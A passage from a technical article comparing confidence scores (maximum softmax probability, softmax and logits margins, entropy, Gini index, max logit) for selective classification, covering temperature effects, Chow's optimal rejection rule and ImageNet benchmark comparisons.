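Any two of the scores other than max logit rank the predictions in at least one of the four pairs differently, so no two of them are equivalent in general.

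### How far apart the rankings can be

One way to measure how large a disagreement can get is to take a prediction with an MSP of 0.95 in a thousand-class model, distribute the remaining 0.05 of probability in the way that most lowers a given score, and find the lowest MSP with which another prediction could still outrank it on that score.

| Score | Lowest MSP that can outrank 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Negative Gini index | 0.949 |
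| Softmax margin | 0.90 |
| Negative entropy | 0.77 |
| Logits margin | 0.02 |

The bounds on the Gini index imply that it can hardly differ from MSP here. The softmax margin can differ slightly more, because it always lies between 2p_1 − 1 and p_1. Negative entropy can differ much more. For example, it ranks a prediction with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23 (−0.539) above one with 0.95 on the predicted class and the rest spread evenly over 999 others (−0.544).

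The logits margin can rank a prediction with a very low MSP above one with a very high MSP, because it is the log of the ratio between the top two probabilities. If the predicted class has probability 0.95 and a single rival has 0.05, the ratio is 19. If the predicted class has only 0.02 and the other 999 classes share 0.98 equally, each rival has about 0.001 and the ratio is about 20. The second prediction ranks higher, although it would be wrong 98 per cent of the time if the probabilities were accurate. In general, the logits margin lies between log(p_1/(1 − p_1)) and that value plus log(C − 1). This range is 6.9 wide for a thousand classes and doesn't shrink as confidence rises.

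Such extreme cases are probably rare, but real networks place a lot of probability on unlikely classes. Cattelan and Silva found that in EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet classifier, the classes ranked 100th and lower together add about twice as much to the softmax denominator as the runner-up does. These classes therefore affect MSP more than the runner-up does, but they have no effect on the logits margin.

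### Max logit and an arbitrary offset

In the table, max logit always gives the same order as MSP, but only because the logits there are log-probabilities. Adding 3 to all eleven of B's logits raises its max logit from −0.69 to 2.31, which moves B ahead of A. B's other five scores, and its rank by each, stay the same. For any pair of predictions, adding a large enough constant to the logits of the one with the lower max logit reverses their order by that score.

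### Temperature can change the MSP ranking

Temperature scaling can change how MSP ranks predictions when there are three or more classes. With two classes the ranking stays the same, because MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), which rises with the logits margin m at every temperature T. Papers often state that the ranking is unchanged without limiting the claim to two classes. For example, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) states that temperature scaling "improves calibration without changing the ranking of MSP".

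The mistake may come from confusing the order of classes within one input with the order of inputs by confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which proposed temperature scaling to calibrate networks, correctly points out that the temperature T does not change the predicted class and so does not affect accuracy. The other classes also keep their order within each input. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) explains, with a three-class example, that T can still change the order of inputs by confidence, which is the order selective classification depends on entirely.

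The reason is easiest to see when the effect of temperature is written in terms of probabilities, as in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025):

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_C^(1/T)).

Two inputs with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) can have different MSPs after temperature scaling, because the denominator of the scaled MSP depends on all the probabilities. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0) both have an MSP of 0.6. At T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, the MSPs become 0.82 and 0.69. At T = 2, which takes square roots instead, they become 0.46 and 0.55, so the second input ranks higher.

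For predictions A and B, a small change in temperature is enough:

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.240 | A |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.559 | 0.564 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.909 | B |

Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP), but they consider this very rare. In their example, one input has logits (−2, −3, −3) and the other has (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher MSP at T = 1 (0.576 versus 0.512), but the second has the higher MSP at T = 3 (0.428 versus 0.411). They argue that two inputs have equal MSP only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are "finely tuned", so temperature scaling can reorder only a tiny share of inputs.

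The first part of the argument is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, the two MSPs are equal only at T ≈ 1.72. The first input ranks higher at all lower temperatures, and the second at all higher ones. Moving from T = 1 to T = 3 therefore swaps every pair whose MSPs cross exactly once between those temperatures, so the crossing doesn't need to be at the chosen temperature.

Swaps can also be common in practice. For EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet, Cattelan and Silva reduced the NAURC of MSP from 0.440 to 0.196 by changing only the temperature, tuned on separate data. AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.861. Since AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order, more than 8 per cent of those pairs must have swapped. The effect varies between networks. For VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, the tuned temperature left both measures almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot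 likewise found little change in selective classification when they calibrated three CIFAR-100 networks with temperature scaling.

### The low-temperature limit

As T falls towards zero, all four softmax-based scores come to rank predictions by the logits margin. To see why, let r = exp(−m/T), the weight of the runner-up relative to the predicted class. As T falls, r goes to zero, and the weights of the lower classes go to zero faster still. If no other class ties with the runner-up, only r matters in the end:

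- MSP ≈ 1 − r
- Softmax margin ≈ 1 − 2r
- Negative Gini index ≈ −2r
- Negative entropy ≈ −(1 + m/T) r

A larger m makes r smaller, which raises the first three scores. It also raises negative entropy, because (1 + x) exp(−x) falls as x grows. Cattelan and Silva derive an equivalent approximation for MSP.

If k classes tie for second place, as the ten rivals in B do, kr replaces r in the approximations for MSP, the Gini index and entropy, and the softmax margin becomes about 1 − (k + 1)r. This doesn't change the limit, because at a low enough temperature any difference in m outweighs a constant factor. A tie does matter when two predictions have exactly the same logits margin, since that score can't separate them but the softmax-based scores still may, because they also depend on the lower classes.

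How low the temperature has to be depends on the number of classes. In MSP's denominator, the rivals' combined weight relative to the predicted class is at least r and at most (C − 1)r. MSP is therefore certain to agree with the logits margin on two predictions whenever

T < (difference between their logits margins) / log(C − 1).

For A and B this gives 2.08/2.30 = 0.903, and they actually swap at about 0.908. With a thousand classes and logits margins that differ by 1, agreement is certain only below T ≈ 0.14, although the scores often agree at much higher temperatures. In EfficientNet-B3, for example, the tuned temperature reduced the combined weight of the classes ranked 100th and lower from 2 to 0.005 times the runner-up's weight.

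Liang and colleagues state the same limit as Lemma 3.1 of their paper. They multiply the logits by a factor λ instead of dividing by T, so their large λ corresponds to a low temperature. For large λ, and with no tied logits, the lemma gives these approximations:

- MSP: exp(−exp(−λm))
- DOCTOR's score: 1 − exp(2 exp(−λm))
- Negative entropy: −exp(−λm)

The first two expressions agree with the results above, since exp(−r) ≈ 1 − r and 1 − exp(2r) ≈ −2r when r is small. The expression for entropy lacks the factor 1 + λm. For example, with two classes and λm = 5, negative entropy is −0.040, but the lemma's expression gives −0.007.

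The proof takes the logarithm of entropy and drops log(λm) because it is small next to λm. This is accurate enough for the logarithm, but when the proof exponentiates again, the dropped term becomes a missing factor of λm. The resulting entropy estimate is therefore wrong, and the error grows with λ. The lemma's conclusion about ranking still holds, because negative entropy rises with m with or without that factor.

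### The high-temperature limit

At very high temperatures, every class's probability approaches 1/C, and the scores rank predictions by the small differences that remain. For small x, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. Writing μ for the mean of an input's logits, the softmax formula becomes

p_k ≈ (1 + (z_k − μ)/T) / C.

At large T, MSP is approximately (1 + (z_1 − μ)/T)/C, so it ranks predictions by how far the largest logit is above the mean. The softmax margin is approximately (z_1 − z_2)/(CT) because the mean cancels, so its ranking is again that of the logits margin.

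For entropy and the Gini index, the first-order differences cancel because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. What remains is the sum of their squares. If V is the variance of the input's logits, the average of (z_k − μ)² over all classes, then

- Negative entropy ≈ −log C + V/(2T²)
- Negative Gini index ≈ 1/C − 1 + V/(CT²)

Both scores therefore rank predictions by the variance of the logits. The table puts the two limits together, again leaving out ties.

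| Score | Ranking as T falls to zero | Ranking as T grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | z_1 − z_2 | z_1 − μ |
| Softmax margin | z_1 − z_2 | z_1 − z_2 |
| Negative entropy | z_1 − z_2 | V |
| Negative Gini index | z_1 − z_2 | V |
| Logits margin | z_1 − z_2 | z_1 − z_2 |
| Max logit | z_1 | z_1 |

If a network's logits have a mean μ of zero for every input, z_1 − μ equals the max logit. As the temperature of such a network is lowered from very high to very low, its MSP ranking changes from the max logit ranking to the logits margin ranking.

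The softmax margin ranks predictions the same way at very low and very high temperatures, but it can rank them differently in between. Suppose each of the eighteen classes added to E has a probability of one in a million. The softmax margin then ranks F above E at T = 0.5 (0.997 against 0.991), E above F at T = 1 (0.85 against 0.79), and F above E again at T = 50 (0.0043 against 0.0034). The order reverses twice, so checking only a very low and a very high temperature doesn't establish that a ranking is stable.

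At high temperatures, unlikely classes can determine how MSP, negative entropy and the negative Gini index rank predictions. Suppose prediction J has logits (1, 0.9, −10) and prediction K has logits (3, 0, 0). At T = 1, K is clearly more confident, with an MSP of 0.91 against 0.52 and a negative entropy of −0.37 against −0.69. In the high-temperature limit, all three scores rank J first. MSP then ranks predictions by how far the largest logit is above the mean, which is 3.7 for J and 2 for K. The other two scores rank them by the variance of the logits, which is 26.6 for J and 2 for K. J's top two classes are almost tied, and its advantage comes entirely from the third class, whose very low logit lowers the mean and raises the variance. The softmax margin still ranks K first, because in this limit it depends only on the top two logits.

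## Which ranking is optimal when the probabilities are right

When two scores order a pair of predictions differently, the better order puts the one more likely to be right first. If the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the prediction is right, so no other score can give a better ranking. Another score can do better only if the probabilities are wrong or the goal is something other than avoiding errors.

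### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the optimal rule for rejecting inputs. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε, between 0 and 1. Let η be the probability that the prediction for a given input is right. Accepting the prediction has an expected loss of 1 − η, so accepting is better than rejecting when η > 1 − ε. With true class probabilities, η equals p_1, and the rule becomes a threshold on MSP. When ε = 0.1, the rule accepts predictions with an MSP above 0.9 and sends the cat photograph, whose MSP is 0.67, to a person.

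In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that the optimal strategy has the same form whether the operator penalizes rejections, caps the error rate or fixes the coverage, and that only the threshold differs. If several predictions tie at the threshold, the operator may have to accept some of them at random to meet the target exactly.

Suppose coverage is fixed, so the operator accepts k of n predictions. The expected number of errors among them is the sum of 1 − η over the accepted predictions. Swapping an accepted prediction for a rejected one with a higher η lowers this sum, so the sum is smallest when the operator accepts the k predictions with the highest η. This holds for every k, so ranking by η gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the lowest expected AURC.

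A score that reverses the order of any two predictions with different values of η has a higher expected risk at some coverage than ranking by η. In the earlier example, prediction A had an MSP of 0.55 with one other class close behind, and B had an MSP of 0.50 with ten classes far behind. Both margins rank B above A. If the probabilities are right, accepting B instead of A causes five more errors on average per hundred such pairs.

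The result is about expected errors, so another score can still beat MSP on a particular test set by luck. Even the optimal ranking is usually imperfect, with a NAURC above 0, because nothing in a truly ambiguous input reveals whether the prediction will be right.

With true probabilities, one could also measure selective risk without labels, because the expected error rate among accepted predictions would equal their average 1 − MSP. Chow's paper has a version of this relation, in which the error rate follows from how the rejection rate varies with the threshold. On labelled data, a clear gap between the observed error rate and the average 1 − MSP shows that the probabilities are wrong.

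### Other losses favour other scores

Chow's argument works for any loss if expected loss replaces the chance of an error. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) apply it to three common losses and show that entropy and the Gini index are expected losses too.

| Loss if the true class is y | Expected loss | Best score | Expected loss for the cat photograph |
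|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | 1 − p_1 | MSP | 0.33 |
| Brier: squared error of the whole probability vector | 1 − G | Negative Gini index | 0.49 |
| Log: −log p_y | entropy | Negative entropy | 0.83 |

Here G is again the sum of squared probabilities. The entropy row follows directly from the definition of entropy as the average of −log p_y. For the Brier score, the target vector has a 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere, so the squared error is

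(1 − p_y)² + (sum of the other p_k²) = 1 − 2p_y + G.

The average of p_y over the true class is G, so the expected loss is 1 − 2G + G = 1 − G.

The choice of loss can change which prediction to accept first. For example, prediction C has probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and prediction D has 0.58, 0.42 and 0. An operator who only counts errors should accept C first because it is more likely to be right. A forecaster who publishes the full set of probabilities and is scored by log loss should publish D first, because its expected loss is 0.68, compared with 0.95 for C. D also has the lower expected Brier score.

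The Gini index is also the error rate of a classifier that draws its answer at random from the softmax probabilities. Ranking by the Gini index is therefore optimal for such a classifier even when only errors count.

Neither margin is one of these expected losses. If the probabilities are right, the softmax margin is how much the chance of being correct would fall if the classifier gave its second choice instead of its first. An operator can use it to judge how clear the choice between those two answers is, but not how often the chosen answer is wrong.

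Hofman and colleagues tested matching the score to the loss with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts forest cover type from map data. They rejected the most uncertain predictions first and measured each of the three losses on the rest. For each loss, the matching score gave the best order, and the advantage was largest for zero-one loss. The results are averages of only three runs, but they agree with the theory. Hofman and colleagues also warn that poor probability estimates make the ranking less reliable and reduce the gain.

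When some errors are worse than others, the best prediction can change as well as the ranking. Suppose that failing to recognise a fox has a loss of 10 and any other error has a loss of 1. For the cat photograph, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.245 + 10 × 0.090 = 1.145, while answering "fox" has an expected loss of 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.91. The best answer is therefore "fox", and the right score for ranking the photograph is −0.91. MSP and the five alternatives cannot supply this score because they do not include the losses.

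### The likelihood ratio and the logits margin

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) derive MSP in a different way that also gives a condition for the logits margin. They treat selective classification as a choice between two hypotheses, that the prediction is right and that it is wrong, and apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let f_right and f_wrong be the densities of the inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong, both positive on the same set of inputs. The lemma implies that a threshold on f_right/f_wrong accepts the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

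Bayes' rule connects this ratio to η. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

η / (1 − η) = (f_right / f_wrong) × a / (1 − a).

The last factor is the same for every input, so the likelihood ratio and η rank predictions identically. The lemma therefore agrees with Chow's rule. It also implies that ranking by η gives the best AUROC, because this ranking accepts the fewest errors at every rate of rejecting correct predictions.

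MSP is optimal under Heng and Soh's assumption that p_1 = η for every input. They call this calibration, but it is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which concerns only averages. Under ordinary calibration, half of the predictions with an MSP of 0.8 could be right every time and the other half only 60 per cent of the time. MSP would rank the two halves equally, so a score that ranked the first half higher would do better.

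For the logits margin, they add the condition that L, the total probability outside the top two classes, is much smaller than p_2. The reason is the identity

p_1 / p_2 = p_1 / (1 − p_1) × (1 + L / p_2).

The logits margin equals the log odds of being right plus log(1 + L/p_2), where p_2 is the second-highest probability and L is the total probability of all classes below the top two. With two classes, L is zero and the margin is exactly optimal. With more classes, the extra term can vary between inputs, so the margin is only approximately optimal. The proof includes this qualification, although the theorem is worded as "optimal". If L never exceeds a tenth of p_2, the extra term stays below 0.1, and the margin can misorder only pairs of inputs with nearly equal chances of being right, such as 0.900 and 0.908.

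It is less clear how often real classifiers meet this condition. Heng and Soh cite high top-5 accuracy, but L can still be large compared with p_2 when the true class is usually among the five most probable, especially for a confident prediction, where p_2 is itself tiny. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the weight of the second-ranked class, so L was far from negligible. The condition is stricter than necessary, because if L/p_2 were large but the same for every input, the extra term would be a constant and the ranking would still be optimal.

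Heng and Soh also recommend the logits margin because temperature scaling doesn't change its ranking, which they say makes it robust to miscalibration. This protects the ranking from a wrong common scale but doesn't make it correct, since any pair that the margin reverses at one temperature stays reversed at all the others.

### When the probabilities are wrong

A classifier can make as few errors as possible and still output badly wrong probabilities, so high accuracy is no evidence that the probabilities are right. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that zero-one loss is "proper" but not "strictly proper". The true probabilities minimise it, but so do any others with the same most probable class.

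MSP can be far from η and still give the optimal ranking, as long as a higher MSP always goes with a higher η. The ranking suffers when errors differ between inputs with similar MSPs. For instance, a classifier might be right on 90 per cent of the images it labels "cat" with an MSP of 0.9, but on only 70 per cent of those it labels "dog" with the same MSP. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better than a single threshold on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can correct a bias that all "dog" predictions share, but they don't change the order within each class.

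If the true probabilities are the softmax of z/T, where z is the logit vector and the temperature T is the same for every input, dividing the logits by T makes ranking by maximum softmax probability (MSP) optimal. If the right T varies between inputs, no single value corrects the whole ranking. Label smoothing is one cause of this variation.

Rabanser and Papernot describe a test of how much a classifier's confidence ranking can still be improved. The test trains a second model to predict whether the classifier is right on each input. If this model does better than the classifier's own confidence, the confidence score is missing usable information; otherwise, there is little ranking error left to remove. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks came closer to a perfect ranking than temperature scaling did, because averaging adds information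 from other networks and temperature scaling only rescales the original logits.

### Four overlapping classes

The artificial problem by Liang and colleagues illustrates these points well because its true probabilities have a simple formula. Points in a plane belong to four equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, and the centres w_k are at (±0.71, ±0.71), all at distance 1 from the origin. The logit for class k at a point x is the dot product w_k · x. The decision boundaries are the two axes. About 6.7 per cent of the points fall on the wrong side, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on this problem.

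In this problem, the true probabilities are the softmax of the logits multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.67. This is because the density of class k at x is proportional to exp(−|x − w_k|² / 0.30), and when the square is expanded, only the factor exp(w_k · x / 0.15) differs between classes. This scale is therefore special here, although Liang and colleagues remark that no scale between the two extremes is "canonical". The scales they tested (0.1, 1, 2 and 4) are all too small to give the true probabilities.

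For a point (x_1, x_2) and scale λ, the MSP is a product with one factor for each axis:

MSP = s(√2 λ|x_1|) × s(√2 λ|x_2|), where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The logits margin is √2 λ times the smaller of |x_1| and |x_2|, so it ranks points exactly by their distance from the nearest boundary. The table compares three points.

| Score | (1, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.15, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, scale 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.259 | 0.255 |
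| MSP, scale 1 | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.306 |
| MSP, scale 2 | 0.538 | 0.449 | 0.365 |
| MSP, scale 4 | 0.636 | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| **MSP, scale 6.67 (true chance of being right)** | **0.720** | **0.834** | **0.647** |
| MSP, scale 20 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.972 |
| Max logit, scale 1 | 0.778 | 0.354 | 0.212 |
| Logits margin, scale 1 | 0.141 | 0.354 | 0.212 |

The true order is (0.25, 0.25), then (1, 0.1), then (0.15, 0.15). At scales 0.1, 1 and 2, MSP wrongly puts (1, 0.1) first, as max logit does at every scale. At scale 20, MSP gives the same order as the logits margin, which wrongly puts (1, 0.1) last. The point (1, 0.1) is the closest of the three to a boundary, but it has only one boundary nearby. The point (0.15, 0.15) is slightly further away but has two boundaries nearby, so its prediction can be wrong in two ways.

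Even at the right scale, the other softmax scores misrank some points. The softmax margin ranks (0.15, 0.15) above (1, 0.1) (0.49 against 0.44). Entropy and the Gini index both rank (1, 0.1) above (0.19, 0.19), although the prediction at (0.19, 0.19) is slightly more likely to be right (0.735 against 0.720).

Liang and colleagues found that the logits margin did best among the scores they compared. They attribute this to the margin rejecting points near the boundaries, where a small change can flip the prediction, while the softmax-based scores mostly reject points near the origin. In this problem, the margin's ranking is nearly optimal. With 80 per cent of the points accepted, the Gaussian formulas give an expected error rate of about 2.6 per cent for MSP at scale 1 and 1.6 per cent for the logits margin. The best possible rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point lower than the margin's.

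Scores other than margins can also reject points near the boundaries. At 80 per cent coverage, the logits margin rejects everything within about 0.24 of a boundary, and MSP at scale 6.67 rejects everything within about 0.23. At scale 1, however, MSP accepts (1.4, 0), which lies on a boundary, where a prediction has only an even chance of being right. For MSP, the poor rejection pattern that Liang and colleagues attribute to softmax-based scores comes mainly from the scale.

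Liang and colleagues also tested the same classifier on changed data. When they moved each coordinate by a random amount of up to 0.5, the margin still did best. When they moved it by up to 2, the margin lost its lead at high coverage. At that noise level, the point (2, 0.1) has a 48 per cent chance of being right and (1, 1) only 32 per cent, yet the margin ranks (1, 1) much higher. The classifier's error rate is then about 54 per cent, and Liang and colleagues argue that the case matters little because nobody would deploy such a poor classifier. Still, it shows that distance from the nearest boundary is a good guide only while most errors occur close to a boundary.

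## How the scores compare on ordinary test data

Finding the best score for a real network takes experiments, because nobody knows in advance how far the network's softmax probabilities are from the true ones. Cattelan and Silva tested MSP and all five alternatives on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using test images of the same kind as the training images. Several smaller comparisons followed in 2025 and 2026.

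### Two networks with opposite results

The 84 classifiers include every ImageNet model in the PyTorch library at the time, plus some from a second public collection, mainly ones that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They range from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to 2022 designs such as ConvNeXt and MaxViT. Cattelan and Silva randomly split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images ten times, each time setting aside 5,000 for tuning and measuring the scores on the other 45,000. The untuned scores don't use the 5,000 tuning images, so a new split affects them only by slightly changing the test images.

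Cattelan and Silva report results for every score on two networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16. They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because it had the lowest AUROC with MSP of all the models Galil and colleagues reported. They chose VGG16 as a typical less accurate network on which MSP already works well.

| Score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | AUROC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 | AUROC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
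| Logits margin | **0.194** | **0.860** | 0.205 | 0.848 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.799 | 0.190 | 0.860 |
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.773 | **0.184** | **0.866** |
| Negative Gini index | 0.449 | 0.767 | 0.186 | 0.865 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.689 | 0.197 | 0.856 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | 0.635 | 0.338 | 0.788 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the logits margin has less than half the NAURC of MSP. On VGG16, MSP is best and the logits margin comes fifth. Max logit is last on both networks, far behind the other scores. On each network, the six scores rank in the same order by NAURC as by AUROC.

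A poor choice of confidence score can cancel the whole benefit of a much better classifier. If an operator picked the coverage at random, the expected error rate among accepted predictions on EfficientNet-V2-XL would be 3.7 per cent with the logits margin, 7.0 per cent with MSP and about 9.1 per cent with negative entropy. The rate with negative entropy is slightly worse than that of VGG16 with MSP (8.9 per cent), although VGG16 misclassifies 28 per cent of all images and EfficientNet-V2-XL only 14 per cent.

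Leaving max logit aside, the less a score depends on the unlikely classes, the better it does on EfficientNet-V2-XL. The logits margin ignores them and does best, while entropy gives them the most weight and does worst. VGG16 doesn't fit this pattern, since its two best scores, MSP and the Gini index, depend on those classes more than the logits margin does but less than entropy does.

The standard deviations over the ten splits are about 0.003 for EfficientNet-V2-XL and 0.001 or less for VGG16. They understate the uncertainty because every split reuses 90 per cent of the same images. With new images each time, the spread would be roughly three times as large, but most of the gaps between scores on EfficientNet-V2-XL would still be clear. On VGG16, however, MSP leads the Gini index by only 0.002, and Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 too small to see on a risk-coverage curve.

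They also tried two other untuned scores, one from work on document recognition and one from work on recognising buildings. Neither improved on MSP.

### Average positive gain

To summarise all 84 classifiers, Cattelan and Silva define the average positive gain (APG). For each classifier, they subtract the score's NAURC from that of MSP. If the difference is more than 0.01 it counts as a gain, and otherwise the classifier counts as zero:

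APG = (gain_1 + gain_2 + … + gain_84) / 84.

The reasoning is that anyone with some labelled data can check whether a new score beats MSP on their own classifier, and go back to MSP if it doesn't. On this view, cases where the new score does worse than MSP shouldn't count, because they never occur in practice.

| Untuned score | Average positive gain over MSP |
|---|---|
| Logits margin | 0.055 |
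| Softmax margin | 0.020 |
| Max logit | 0 |
| Negative entropy | 0 |
| Negative Gini index | 0 |

Max logit, negative entropy and the negative Gini index each have an average of zero. No term in the average can be negative, so every term must be zero, which means that none of these scores beat MSP by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 classifiers.

The APG does not show how much worse than MSP a score is. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the Gini index is worse by 0.008 and max logit by 0.33, but both count as zero. Small gains also count as zero, such as the logits margin's 0.008 improvement over MSP on MobileNet-V3-Large.

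The logits margin needs no tuning in the sense that its formula has nothing to tune, but the figure of 0.055 assumes that someone has used labelled data to decide, for each classifier, whether to use it. An operator without labelled data has to choose one score and accept the losses as well as the gains.

In the full tables by model, the logits margin beats MSP on 58 classifiers and does worse on 26. Including every gain and loss reduces its average advantage from 0.055 to about 0.050. The reduction is small because the losses average 0.018 and never exceed 0.036, while the 56 gains above 0.01 average 0.083. For this collection, switching from MSP to the logits margin without checking would have helped on average.

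### Where the logits margin loses to MSP

| Classifier | Accuracy | NAURC, MSP | NAURC, logits margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | **0.223** | 0.259 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | **0.191** | 0.208 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | **0.147** | 0.154 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 0.301 | **0.180** |
| MNASNet 0.5 | 67.8% | **0.224** | 0.232 |
| MNASNet 0.75 | 71.2% | 0.306 | **0.226** |
| MNASNet 1.0 | 73.5% | **0.183** | 0.200 |
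| MNASNet 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.327 | **0.205** |

The same score tends to be better across a whole family of networks. MSP is better on AlexNet, all eight VGG networks, all four DenseNets and both SqueezeNets. The logits margin is better on all twelve EfficientNets, all four ConvNeXts, all six Swin transformers and all fifteen RegNets, though the difference is negligible on the largest RegNet. The logits margin's 58 wins are therefore far from independent, and 58 out of 84 is not the probability that it will be better on a new network. A library with more VGGs and fewer RegNets would have given it fewer wins.

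The way each network was trained explains which score is better on it much more than its design or accuracy does. Accuracy is still related to the result. The logits margin is better on 45 of the 47 classifiers that are more than 78 per cent accurate, but on only 13 of the other 37. However, MSP is slightly better on ViT-L/16-384, the third most accurate classifier in the collection. The four MNASNets are even harder to explain by accuracy. They are the same design at four widths, and accuracy rises steadily with width, yet the better score alternates from one width to the next.

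The logits margin is also much more consistent than MSP. Its NAURC ranges from about 0.15 to 0.26 across the 84 classifiers, while that of MSP ranges from 0.15 to 0.44. The gap between them varies mostly because MSP does very well on some networks and very poorly on others. So the logits margin is the safer of the two for an ImageNet classifier when you don't know how it was trained, even though MSP is often a little better.

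### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The more recent comparisons cover fewer scores and fewer networks. *ShiftGuard* compares MSP and entropy on CIFAR-10, using a single ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Despite the paper's name, its test images are ordinary ones. The network was 92.9 per cent accurate, with 708 errors in 10,000 test images, and the two scores were almost indistinguishable:

| | MSP | Negative entropy |
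|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92299 | 0.92332 |
| AURC | 0.00860 | 0.00857 |
| Errors among the top 5,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors among the top 8,000 | 98 | 98 |
| Errors among the top 9,000 | 283 | 281 |

On this network, entropy added almost nothing to MSP. The rank correlation between the two scores rounds to 1.000. Entropy's higher AUROC corresponds to a net gain of roughly 2,200 correctly ranked pairs, out of about 6.6 million pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The 95 per cent interval for this difference, from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the test images, includes zero. By the same test, a logistic regression that combined the two scores did no better than either alone.

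On EfficientNet-V2-XL, by contrast, entropy was far worse than MSP. The number of classes probably explains part of the difference, because hundreds of unlikely classes can't distort entropy when there are only ten. The ResNet-18 was also very confident, with an average MSP of 0.981 on a separate set of 1,000 images, and the scores have less room to differ when one class has nearly all the probability. The experiment used one training run, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

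Music classification gave larger differences. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, trained a network to identify which of twelve ragas (melodic frameworks of Indian classical music) was being performed in a 30-second extract from a concert. They used several untuned scores as baselines for a method of their own:

| Score | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve for errors |
|---|---|---|
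| Energy score (log-sum-exp) | 86.3% | 56.9% |
| Negative entropy | 84.5% | 53.7% |
| MSP | 83.6% | 50.6% |
| Softmax margin | 82.5% | 44.3% |

The last column measures how well each score picks out the rare errors, and higher is better. The softmax margin is the worst of the four on both measures, and entropy is better than MSP. This reverses the order on EfficientNet-V2-XL. Singh and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the AUROC gap of less than one point between entropy and MSP may be noise. The six-point difference between MSP and the softmax margin in the last column is less likely to be noise.

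Max logit might have done well on this network too, because with twelve classes it stays within about 2.5 of the log-sum-exp, but Singh and colleagues didn't test it. Their own method, a small additional network trained to recognise errors, reached an AUROC of 99.5 per cent, which suggests that all the untuned scores missed a lot of usable information.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite for the energy score in their ImageNet test with a ResNet-34. They used each score to choose which machine-made labels to keep without human checking, while holding the expected share of wrong labels among those kept below a target. They judged the scores by "power", the share of all correct labels that the procedure keeps. MSP and DOCTOR's Gini score had high power, but the energy score did not. They found no reason to prefer the Gini score, so they used MSP for their main experiments. With a target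 of 10 per cent and 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, MSP kept 79 per cent of the correct labels, and 9.8 per cent of the labels kept were wrong. Both figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

The similar results for MSP and the Gini score agree with Cattelan and Silva's findings. Their collection includes a ResNet-34 with the same 26.7 per cent error rate, on which MSP also beat the logits margin, with an AURC of 0.083 against 0.087. Huang and colleagues' choice of MSP therefore suited this network, but it would have been a poor choice for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

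Xia and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, to study label smoothing. They report that other softmax-based scores behaved much like MSP, and that scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did poorly at selective classification. However, they deliberately used simple training recipes, whereas the networks with the largest gaps in Cattelan and Silva's study were mostly trained with recipes optimised for accuracy.

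Across these results, the Gini index stays close to MSP and gives no useful improvement, while entropy ranges from slightly better than MSP to much worse. The evidence for the logits margin comes mainly from the 84 older classifiers, because *ShiftGuard*, Singh and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

### False differences from too few thresholds

Some published differences between scores come from how researchers calculated the results. The gap between MSP and DOCTOR's equivalent D_β rule is probably an example, since Granese and colleagues mention in their appendix that a limited number of thresholds makes their results imprecise.

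An ROC curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted, with one point for each threshold. If a program tries only a few thresholds and joins the points with straight lines, it treats predictions whose scores fall between two neighbouring thresholds as tied.

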